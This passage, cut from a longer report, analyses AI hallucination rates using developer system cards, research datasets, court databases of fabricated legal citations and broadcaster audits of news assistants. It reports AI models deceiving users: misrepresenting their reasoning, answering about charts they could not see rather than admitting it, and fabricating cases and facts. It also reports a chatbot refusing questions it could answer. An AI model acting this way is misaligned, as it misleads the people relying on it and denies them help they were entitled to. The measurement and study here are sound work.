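| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 had been a step backwards. Measured against GPT-5 instead, GPT-5.2 reduced answers with a major error by about a fifth.

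The row for GPT-5 is surprising. In August, 4.5% of the reasoning model's claims were false and 4.8% of its answers contained major errors. By December the rate for claims had fallen to a quarter of its August level, while the rate for answers had risen by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions, so the prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims must have changed. If GPT-5's rate in the August card is compared with GPT-5.2's in the December card, the rate of false claims appears to have fallen by 82%, from 4.5% to 0.8%. On the December figures for both models, it fell by 27%.

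The GPT-5.2 card also reports that deception became less common in real use but more common on a constructed test. OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which overlaps with hallucination because it includes fabricated facts and citations. Using software that monitored the models' reasoning, OpenAI found deception in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 in live traffic from tests before release. However, on a test that asks about charts after removing the images, GPT-5.2 was more likely to answer anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, the failure rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI says the model put the format instruction ahead of admitting that it couldn't see an image. That explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the format was lenient.

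In 2026 OpenAI's hallucination tests moved to more difficult material. Like the GPT-5.4 launch post, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, which it describes as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". It reports that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, which presumably means that false claims were 23% less common. Answers containing an error were only 3% less common, so GPT-5.5 was hardly an improvement for a reader who needs every statement to be right. The difference was this small because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. An answer with 30% more claims, for example, would contain as many errors as before even with 23% fewer errors per claim.

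Difficult prompts have a statistical advantage because models make more errors on them, so developers need fewer graded answers to detect the same relative improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 6,700 graded answers from each model. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes fewer than 400.

Flagged conversations can also favour the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, but only 5 of those questions are the same. If users flag the 10 that the old model got wrong, the new model will fail on 5 of them and appear to make half as many errors. The bias is smaller when the flags come from models older than both of those being compared, and OpenAI collected them from several earlier models.

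Results from other prompts suggest that this bias isn't the main source of the reported gains. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI describes testing its August 2026 update of ChatGPT on three sets of prompts: flagged conversations, prompts representative of fact-heavy conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. If selecting past failures had produced the gain, it should have been clearly larger on the flagged conversations. According to *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, OpenAI reported a smaller gain on flagged conversations for an earlier release: GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but only 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations.

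The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently the new default on the free and cheapest plans, cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. If most ChatGPT answers go to people on those plans, the overall reduction in errors was probably closer to Luna's figures than to the larger model's.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again used flagged conversations, but the grader now checked whether the new answer repeated the error the user had reported, as well as whether it contained any error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported one, with the largest gains at the fastest settings. The new measure helps check whether known failures have gone away, and it depends less on the grader's ability to find errors unaided. But people can flag only the errors they notice,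 so the set would never include a false statement that looked right to everyone who read it, and such errors are the most likely to do harm.

### What outsiders can no longer see

OpenAI's August 2025 card reported that about one answer in nine from the faster model, and one in 21 from the reasoning model, contained a major error. The 2026 results don't support an equivalent statement about the current models, because OpenAI warns that its rates on the August 2026 prompts "do not reflect production prevalence" and gives a similar warning about the flagged conversations. The current rate also can't be calculated by multiplying the December 2025 rate by each later percentage reduction, since that would mix different prompts, reasoning settings and product lines. The two GPT-5 results from 2025 show how misleading such mixing can be. Without a current rate, nobody outside the company can estimate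 how many flawed answers ChatGPT gives in a day, even with good figures on how many people use it.

The GPT-5.5 card does include one estimate from representative prompts, but under deception instead of hallucination. OpenAI took conversations from GPT-5.4's traffic, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply and labelled the results automatically. "Fabricated facts" appeared to be more common with GPT-5.5 than with its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused false alarms, which is plausible because a reply faithful to the original conversation could look invented once the names and details were gone. The method also gave different rates for GPT-5.4's real replies and its regenerated replies to the same conversations, so the estimates have some bias whatever the cause. The increase is therefore not established, but it suggests that results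 from flagged conversations may not match those from representative ones.

### Other developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also tested one model both ways. For Grok 4.1 it used FActScore's 500 biography questions and a stratified sample of information-seeking queries from production traffic, meaning a sample drawn separately from different groups of queries. According to VentureBeat, the hallucination rate fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22%, while the FActScore error rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. These are reductions of 65% and 70%, much closer together than OpenAI's.

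So the gap between a benchmark and production isn't always large. It may have been small here because xAI sampled only information-seeking queries, which are more like a factual benchmark than ChatGPT traffic as a whole is. xAI's comparison also covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI's two pairs gave opposite results on the same benchmark.

The Gemini 3 Pro results described earlier come from Google's own benchmarks, FACTS and SimpleQA Verified. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers tests for factual hallucinations, "input hallucinations" (presumably about the material given to the model) and resistance to false premises. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Results like these can be used to rank models, but not to calculate how often Gemini or Claude hallucinates in real conversations.

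### Independent evidence from real conversations

Researchers outside AI companies have little access to production traffic, and what they can get is often old. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built the AuthenHallu dataset by selecting 400 dialogues, each with two questions and two answers, from a public collection of a million conversations. People checked every answer and found hallucinations in 163 of the dialogues (41%) and 251 of the 800 answers (31%).

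These rates describe models from 2023, since the conversations took place between April and August of that year. Almost half were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and five of the 400 were with GPT-4. The definition of hallucination is also broader than the one used here, because it includes answers that missed the user's request. Answers that conflicted with known facts made up 157 of the 800, or just under 20%.

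The way Ren and colleagues selected dialogues could have raised or lowered the rate. They kept only English dialogues with exactly two exchanges, dropped requests for stories and code, and chose the dialogues closest to the centre of each topic group. Choosing typical questions may have lowered the rate, since these may be easier than unusual ones, but dropping creative requests may have raised it, since those offer fewer facts to get wrong. All three annotators read half of the dialogues, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One person annotated the other half alone.

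AuthenHallu is more informative about how errors are distributed than about how common they are now. If errors in the two answers of a dialogue had been independent, about 53% of dialogues would have contained at least one, compared with the actual 41%. Both answers were flawed in 88 dialogues, over twice the roughly 39 that independence would predict. The clustering described earlier therefore also appears in real conversations, where some users, with some models and topics, got one bad answer after another. Error rates ranged from 60% for mathematics and for dates to zero for jokes, with medical questions at 36%. These figures are rough because there were so few dialogues per topic, but an average over all traffic clearly depends heavily on what people ask.

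Ren and colleagues also asked six open models to find the hallucinations without web access. Gemma-3-27B found the most, 72%, but nearly half of the answers it flagged contained none. OpenAI's graders are stronger and can search the web, so they should do better, but any automatic count still needs checking.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Korean financial chatbots, includes results from a bank's internal field test of a deployed service that retrieves documents before it answers. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 answers and marked 960 as faulty, for example because they relied on outdated documents. Experts then inspected 434 of the faulty answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 51.6%. If that share held for all 960, about 495 answers would contain hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265 evaluated.

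This estimate assumes that the inspected answers were typical of the faulty ones. If none of the other 526 faulty answers contained a hallucination, the rate would be 9.9%, and if all of them did, it would be 33.1%. Any hallucinations that the assessors missed in the remaining 1,305 answers would raise the rate further. But the count also includes 11 cases where the chatbot refused to answer although it had the information, and 21 where it gave an irrelevant answer. Without those 32 cases, the estimate falls to just under 19%.

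Even at the lower end, this is a high rate for a service with access to the documents. Of the 224 confirmed cases, the largest group was 73 in which the chatbot fabricated details that the documents didn't support. In another 65, it answered questions that the retrieved documents couldn't answer, when it should have abstained.

Cho and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 404 prompts from their benchmark. GPT-4o contradicted the documents, added unsupported material or missed the point in 3.5% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 5.2%. In the deployed service, the same three kinds of error occur in about 14% of answers, roughly three to four times the benchmark rates. The models and the judges differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the questions alone. The benchmark also supplied a controlled set of passages, whereas a live service has to find the right passage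 itself, and when the search fails, the model answers from the wrong pages.

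## Why do fabricated citations in court filings keep increasing?

Courts dealt with more fabricated citations in 2025 than in 2024, and still more in 2026. The best-known count passed 2,300 cases in November 2026, but it is a running total and can only rise. The number of new cases has fallen in each quarter of 2026, although the decline may shrink as more cases are discovered. The jump between 2024 and 2025 was too steep to be explained by worsening models. Most of it must have come from wider use of AI, filers who didn't check the output, and courts and opponents who had learned to look for fabricated citations. The published counts don't show how much each of these contributed.

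### From one case to 2,334

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

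Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, runs *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving fabricated citations. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he started it in April 2025 because he had found little data on how serious the problem was. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

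| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2 to 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The first total comes from beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an early notice of the database, and the second comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). When the second total was reported, about 90% of the decisions dated from 2025.

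Robert also reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth, which would end with about 200 at that pace. These figures seem to be grouped by decision date. They add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 between the end of December and late November. The other 230 or so must be older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the total of 712 at the end of 2025 was about a quarter too low.

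Cases found late will raise the counts for recent quarters too. The third quarter would need 86 more decisions, an increase of 23%, to match the first, which is possible given how many Charlotin missed at the end of 2025. But he is also adding fewer cases per day, a figure that doesn't depend on when courts decided the cases. Either there are fewer cases to find or he is spending less time looking. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

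A separate British count shows no slowdown. Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025. His collection had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 on 28 October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). He includes suspected and disputed cases, though, and counts each case from when he added it rather than when a tribunal decided it.

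### What the database includes

Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for decisions where AI use was only alleged. He states that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

Entries in Charlotin's database do not always involve a punishment. An early 2026 copy lists 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January, and 20 of them ended with only a warning. For most of the 50, the AI tool is given as "Implied", meaning the court inferred the use of AI without naming a product. The inference can be weak. In one entry, a declaration cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The judge considered the mistake inadvertent and denied sanctions.

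Most of the January decisions concern invented cases, but many also involve misused real ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,203 matters in October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. This failure of citation support is harder to catch than an invented case.

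These 933 matters probably overlap heavily with those involving fabrications. Of the 50 January decisions, 17 involved misrepresented material, and 16 of those also involved something fabricated. *Mata* had both kinds of error too. A likely reason is that courts read the rest of a filing closely after finding an invented case, and only then notice the real cases that were misused. If so, filings that cite only real cases, some of which don't support the argument, mostly go uncounted, and the 42% figure is a poor measure of how common they are.

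Courts also take time to rule on a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000 over a brief from the previous year. Many decisions from 2026 must therefore concern documents that people drafted in 2025 with the models of that time. A better model released in the autumn of 2026 could have had very little effect on the count so far.

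### Who files them

On 12 October 2026 Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, while about 20 involved only others, such as experts, judges and prosecutors. The share from people without a lawyer, 60% in Vaquill's count, had hardly changed in a year. The figures in Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* imply that it was 58% of the US cases in October 2025. In Lee's British collection it is 64%.

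Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, examined 114 of the cases involving lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small practices, so a large share of the cases would come from them even if they were no more careless than big firms. Small firms may still be more likely to file fabricated citations, since they have less money for research services and fewer colleagues to check a draft.

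Professionals whose job is to test other people's arguments have made the same mistake. Bloomberg Government reported that the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. In November 2026 a British court criticised a senior prosecutor who had relied on an imaginary precedent. According to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes The Guardian, the precedent came from an AI answer in a web search. A count of people who choose to use a chatbot would miss users like this prosecutor.

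### The Princeton experiment

The number of cases depends on how people use the models as well as on the models themselves. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) at Princeton tested the models directly. They collected court filings that contained AI fabrications and reconstructed the kind of prompt that could have produced each filing. One prompt is a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman be required to pay court fees. It includes details of her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

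The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users at some point. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked all of them in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, one citation gave the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with the volume and page number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

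GPT-3.5 fabricated around 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. By the formula given earlier for whole answers, the chance that a brief with ten citations contains at least one fabricated citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the chance that a citation is fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated citations | Average number in a ten-citation brief | Briefs with at least one, if errors are independent |
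|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 2.5 | 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 0.12 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 0.66 | 49% |

Ten citations per brief is realistic, since the average was about 11 per document if each model wrote one document per prompt. The assumption that fabrications are independent is less realistic. If they cluster as other errors do, fewer briefs would contain a fabrication than the table shows, though the average number of fabrications per brief would be the same.

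Newer models also wrote more citations per document, which makes a fabrication in each document more likely. If GPT-5.1's briefs had 15 citations instead of ten, 64% of them would contain a fabrication. The newer models also cited less famous cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case GPT-3.5 used more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. A less famous case may fit the client's situation better, but a judge is less likely to know it and has to look it up.

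Obscure cases should also be harder for a model to recall, for the same reason that birthdays are. But obscurity can't fully explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and fabricated the fewest.

The experiment's prompts come from filings in which an AI tool had already failed and somebody had noticed, so they may be harder than the average legal request, and the rates are probably too high for legal drafting in general. This selection is unlikely to explain the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, however. Courts had caught many of these filings before GPT-5.1 existed, so the prompts should, if anything, over-represent requests that the older models got wrong.

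The choice of models matters more. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, the best of seven earlier models, and picking the best of several exaggerates any later decline. They put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at 0.001. Multiplying that by seven, to account for the earlier models they could have chosen, still gives less than 1%, so the decline from GPT-4o is probably real. But GPT-5.1 was also a poor choice for the final model, because it did worse than both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's own figures. The experiment includes no model from 2026.

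The experiment also covers only the default models of the free service. A law firm that pays for a stronger model may get fewer fabrications. The description of the experiment doesn't mention a search tool, so the models were apparently citing cases from memory. With search, a model could look up each case before citing it, which should remove many fabrications. It could still misread a real case, an error the experiment didn't count.

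In a blog post on their work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues write that hallucination rates in legal work are "likely not improving" for free or cheap models. This fits the evidence up to the end of 2025, and it matters for the courts because people without lawyers, who account for most of the recorded cases, often use free tools. Liu and colleagues' broader conclusion, that the problem will not correct itself as models improve, goes beyond what their results support.

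### Tools made for lawyers

Legal research companies have built AI tools that retrieve court decisions before answering. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before seeing the results. The three legal tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to both Demir and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

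These rates are per query, so they can't be compared with the Princeton rates, which are per citation. Demir also quotes a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but that figure comes from another study, so the gap between 58% and 33% is a poor measure of how much retrieval helps.

The Stanford result describes products from 2024 that their makers have since changed, and later independent tests give only a partial update. *VLAIR*, published by the evaluation company Vals AI in October 2025, tested ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law. Half of the score depended on accuracy, which required a correct answer with no incorrect elements. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four products scored within four points of one another, and all of them beat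 a group of lawyers who answered the same questions.

Lawyers also make mistakes in legal research, so comparing the AI tools with them gives the tools' error rate a baseline, which the Stanford figures lack. But the Vals score combines accuracy with other qualities, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate. The products also did poorly on questions about specific citations and questions that covered several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Fabricated or misused cases are especially likely in answers to such questions.

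The published results don't include the Lexis and Westlaw products from the Stanford study, so they can't show whether those products have improved. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A vendor with a good score has less reason to withhold it, so the published scores may make legal products as a group look better than they are.

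Court records show that tools made for lawyers still fail in practice, but not how often. In April 2026, a federal appeals court considered the case of a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly (beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026)). Retrieval also can't help when it fails to find the right case. When Demir removed the correct answer from questions in a multiple-choice test, general language models still picked a wrong answer on 38% to 86% of them.

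### The factors behind the count

The number of cases in a database like Charlotin's is roughly the product of five quantities:

cases recorded = filings drafted with AI × share with a fabrication × share left unchecked × share noticed × share recorded.

The second quantity depends on the number of citations per filing and the error rate per citation, through the formula above, so there are six factors in all.

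In a hypothetical example, people draft 100,000 filings with AI in one year. Each has ten citations, and 1.23% of the citations are fabricated, so 11,600 drafts contain at least one fabrication. The filers check and correct 90% of these drafts, which leaves 1,160 flawed filings. Judges or opponents notice 30% of them, and half of those lead to a decision that someone records, which makes 174 recorded cases. The next year, the number of AI-drafted filings doubles, the share of flawed filings noticed rises to 45%, and the share of those recorded rises to 60%. Recorded cases rise to 626, 3.6 times as many, even though the model is just as reliable and filers are just as careful as before.

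Researchers have measured only some of these factors, and mostly outside real filings.

| Factor | Evidence | Likely change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | Surveys of lawyers; little on people without one | Up |
| Citations per filing | Princeton experiment | Up |
| Error rate per citation | Princeton experiment, to late 2025 | Up from a low point in mid-2024; unclear for 2026 |
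| Share left unchecked | No direct measurement | Unclear |
| Share noticed | No direct measurement | Up |
| Share recorded | Partly visible from late additions | Up in 2025; unclear for 2026 |

The best figures for the first factor measure AI use in general rather than drafting. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey of summer associates, who are law students working at firms over the summer. In 2026, 96% said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to have much effect on the count by itself. But the survey can miss heavier use, because a student who asked for one summary in 2025 and drafts whole briefs with AI in 2026 would be recorded as a user in both years. It also leaves out people without a lawyer. Hicks notes that they use the same tools, often because they can't get a lawyer.

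The share of AI-generated citations that go unchecked is the hardest factor to estimate, because court records omit the errors that lawyers catch before filing. Fines have risen, which should encourage checking. Most of the evidence on why people so often rely on AI output without checking it comes from outside the courts.

Courts and opposing lawyers probably notice more fabricated citations than they used to. Opposing lawyers have learned that they can recover the cost of exposing fake cases. Bloomberg Government reported that a court in Illinois ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found the fake cases. Software can now do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave AI agents access to legal databases and web search to find them. An agent built on GPT-5 found every non-existent case, every mismatched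 name, and 83% of the statements that misrepresented a case.

Only 41% of the passages that the GPT-5 agent flagged were errors, even though the researchers had planted errors in half of the excerpts from briefs. In ordinary filings, where errors are presumably rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false. Claude Code, a commercial agent, was right in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. A clerk could use either agent to decide what to look up, but shouldn't reject a citation just because an agent flagged it.

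A decision also doesn't meet Charlotin's rule, and so isn't counted, if the judge notices an invented case but ignores it or mentions it in half a sentence. Judges had reason to explain the problem at length when it was new, but they may discuss it more briefly as it becomes routine. The count would then fall even if the number of fabrications stayed the same.

### What a random sample would show

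None of these counts uses a random sample of court files. Charlotin and Lee collect cases that have already been noticed, and Liu and colleagues combined their own collection with Charlotin's. Even if these collections become more complete, they will count incidents rather than measure how often fabricated citations occur in filings.

These counts are at most a lower bound. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 cases on US federal dockets in the first quarter of 2026. Liu and colleagues report 633,000 pending federal civil cases in 2025. If the two figures cover roughly the same courts, about one pending case in 2,900 led to a recorded problem in that quarter. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about recorded cases, but the true number of affected filings could be several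 times higher.

A researcher could estimate how common fabricated citations are by drawing filings at random and checking every citation, but the sample would have to be large. If one filing in 1,000 contained a fabrication, a sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none, and the researcher would need about 3,000 filings for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Checking citations would also take more than a free database. Liu and colleagues took 27,949 citations from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before ChatGPT existed, and 2,854 of them, about 10%, were missing from CourtListener. Nearly all of those cases must be real. With ten citations per filing, a CourtListener lookup would wrongly flag about two thirds of honest filings, again assuming that each citation is missing independently of the others. Somebody would have to check the missing cases in a commercial database.

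People made citation errors before AI, so a sample of older filings would be needed for comparison. The agents found more than ten human errors in the same older briefs, such as a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. A typo like this can look just like a mismatched citation from a chatbot.

### More use and better detection, or worse models?

The steepest part of the rise in the court count is largely explained by more people using AI and more people looking for its mistakes, so it is weak evidence that the models are unreliable. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers from 2024 and 207 from 2025, almost 15 times as many. In the Princeton experiment, the share of ten-citation briefs with a fabrication rose only about fourfold from the best GPT-4o model to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was also released too late in 2025 to account for many of that year's decisions.

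The database's start date probably exaggerates the jump too. Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025 and had to search for earlier ones, so he probably missed more of them. A court that saw a fabricated citation in 2024 may also not have suspected AI.

The problem is no smaller for the courts if better detection or wider use of AI explains the increase. Better detection would mean that earlier counts missed more flawed filings than recent ones do, and some judges may have relied on cases that never existed. Wider use would give courts more filings to check. Liu and colleagues expect this burden to grow because people will write more filings as AI makes them easier to write.

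The fall during 2026 is harder to explain. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, and OpenAI's results for models after GPT-5.1 support this explanation. But the timing doesn't fit it well. Courts take months to decide, so many of the decisions from the middle of 2026 must concern filings from around the turn of the year, when GPT-5.1 or a model close to it was the free default. Based on the Princeton rates alone, we would have expected more cases in those months.

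ChatGPT with web search may fabricate far fewer cases than the model alone did in the experiment. Lawyers may also have become more careful after two years of publicity and rising fines, or judges may be writing less about each incident. If better models are the main reason, wholly invented cases should become rarer in the database, and misused real cases should make up a growing share of what courts find. The October figure of 42% is a baseline for that comparison.

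## How accurate are AI assistants and answer engines on news and search questions?

Unlike the court counts, audits of AI assistants and answer engines (products that search the web and write an answer with sources) produce error rates. The rates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 5% to over 60%, mostly because the audits use different tasks and definitions of error. In the best-known result, 45% of assistants' answers about the news had a significant fault, but that figure falls to 17% if only factual inaccuracies count.

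### The BBC and EBU studies

In December 2024 the BBC tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the news. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that the BBC opened its website to the assistants and told them to use its articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the 362 answers and found significant issues in 51% of them. Tobitt reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (2025) that Gemini had the highest rate, over 60%, and that Perplexity's was just above 40%. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced a factual error.

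The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then repeated the study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the same four assistants, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added their own questions. A total of 271 journalists reviewed 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

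The broadcasters used the free versions with default settings. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model.

Significant issues appeared in 45% of answers, and issues of any kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. This category covers claims that the cited source doesn't support, answers with no sources, and unverifiable claims about sources. Inaccuracy followed at 20%, missing context at 14%, and opinion presented as fact at 6%.

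| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without misquotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the most faulty answers overall but the fewest with a significant inaccuracy. Its main problem was sourcing, with no link to a specific article or page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with either no link or a link to a site other than the source it named. Without Gemini, the overall rate of faulty answers falls from 45% to about 34%. Gemini also misquoted people more often than the other assistants did, and when misquotations are counted as inaccuracies, the inaccuracy rates of all four assistants are between 18% and 22%.

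Many of the inaccuracies came from old material. Five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA, whose answers don't change over time, can't detect this kind of error.

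### How much of the 45% is inaccuracy?

The EBU published the number of ratings for each assistant, so accuracy faults can be counted separately. Journalists found a significant inaccuracy, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 464 of the 2,709 answers, or 17%. Including misquotations raises this to 20%. Accuracy faults therefore account for only about two fifths of the 45%.

The 17% figure probably understates the hallucination rate somewhat, because some of the sourcing faults were unsupported statements, which also count as hallucinations as defined here. For example, a Perplexity answer included the claim that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited Tagesschau page doesn't. The totals don't show how many such cases there were, because the sourcing category also includes missing links.

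The 17% excludes minor inaccuracies, which would not materially mislead a reader. Journalists recorded these in another 31% of answers. Altogether, 48% of answers had some inaccuracy, slightly more than the 45% with a significant fault of any kind.

OpenAI's own tests found a similar rate of serious errors. In its August 2025 system card, 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers to production prompts contained a major error. The EBU's journalists found a significant inaccuracy in 19.9% of answers from ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. The match is partly luck, since news questions are only a small part of what people ask ChatGPT and the two definitions of a serious error differ. Still, the developer's automatic grader and the publishers' journalists produced similar figures, so the journalists were probably not unusually harsh about accuracy.

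By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The faster GPT-5 model had nearly halved the rate of major errors on OpenAI's test, so the EBU's result for ChatGPT was already out of date. Gemini's free version still ran on the model the broadcasters had tested.

### Objections to the broadcasters' results

The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome. AI assistants compete with them for readers, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws (EBU, 2025). CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is among the media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one product, but they could still be strict with all four. Strictness would matter most for judgements about context and sourcing, and least for clear factual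 errors, such as naming a dead pope as the current one.

Each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. The EBU suspects that this request led Gemini to attribute claims to the named broadcaster without linking to it. If so, the wording accounts for part of Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing faults, and therefore part of the overall 45%. But the broadcasters also helped the assistants by lifting the technical blocks that many of them normally use to keep AI products off their sites.

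The broadcasters started from the searches that audiences made most often, then kept the questions on which the most participants had published something. Difficulty played no part in the choice, so the claim that they chose hard or contested questions is mostly wrong. But 30 questions are a small sample, and results varied widely among them. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant fault other than in sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Another 30 popular questions could have given a noticeably different average.

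The free versions probably gave worse answers than the best products available at the time would have, but they are what most people use. In the BBC's first round, which used paid versions of three of the four assistants, half the answers still had significant faults. Those products were about six months older, so separating the effect of paying from that of newer models would require testing free and paid versions on the same day.

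### Change between the two BBC rounds

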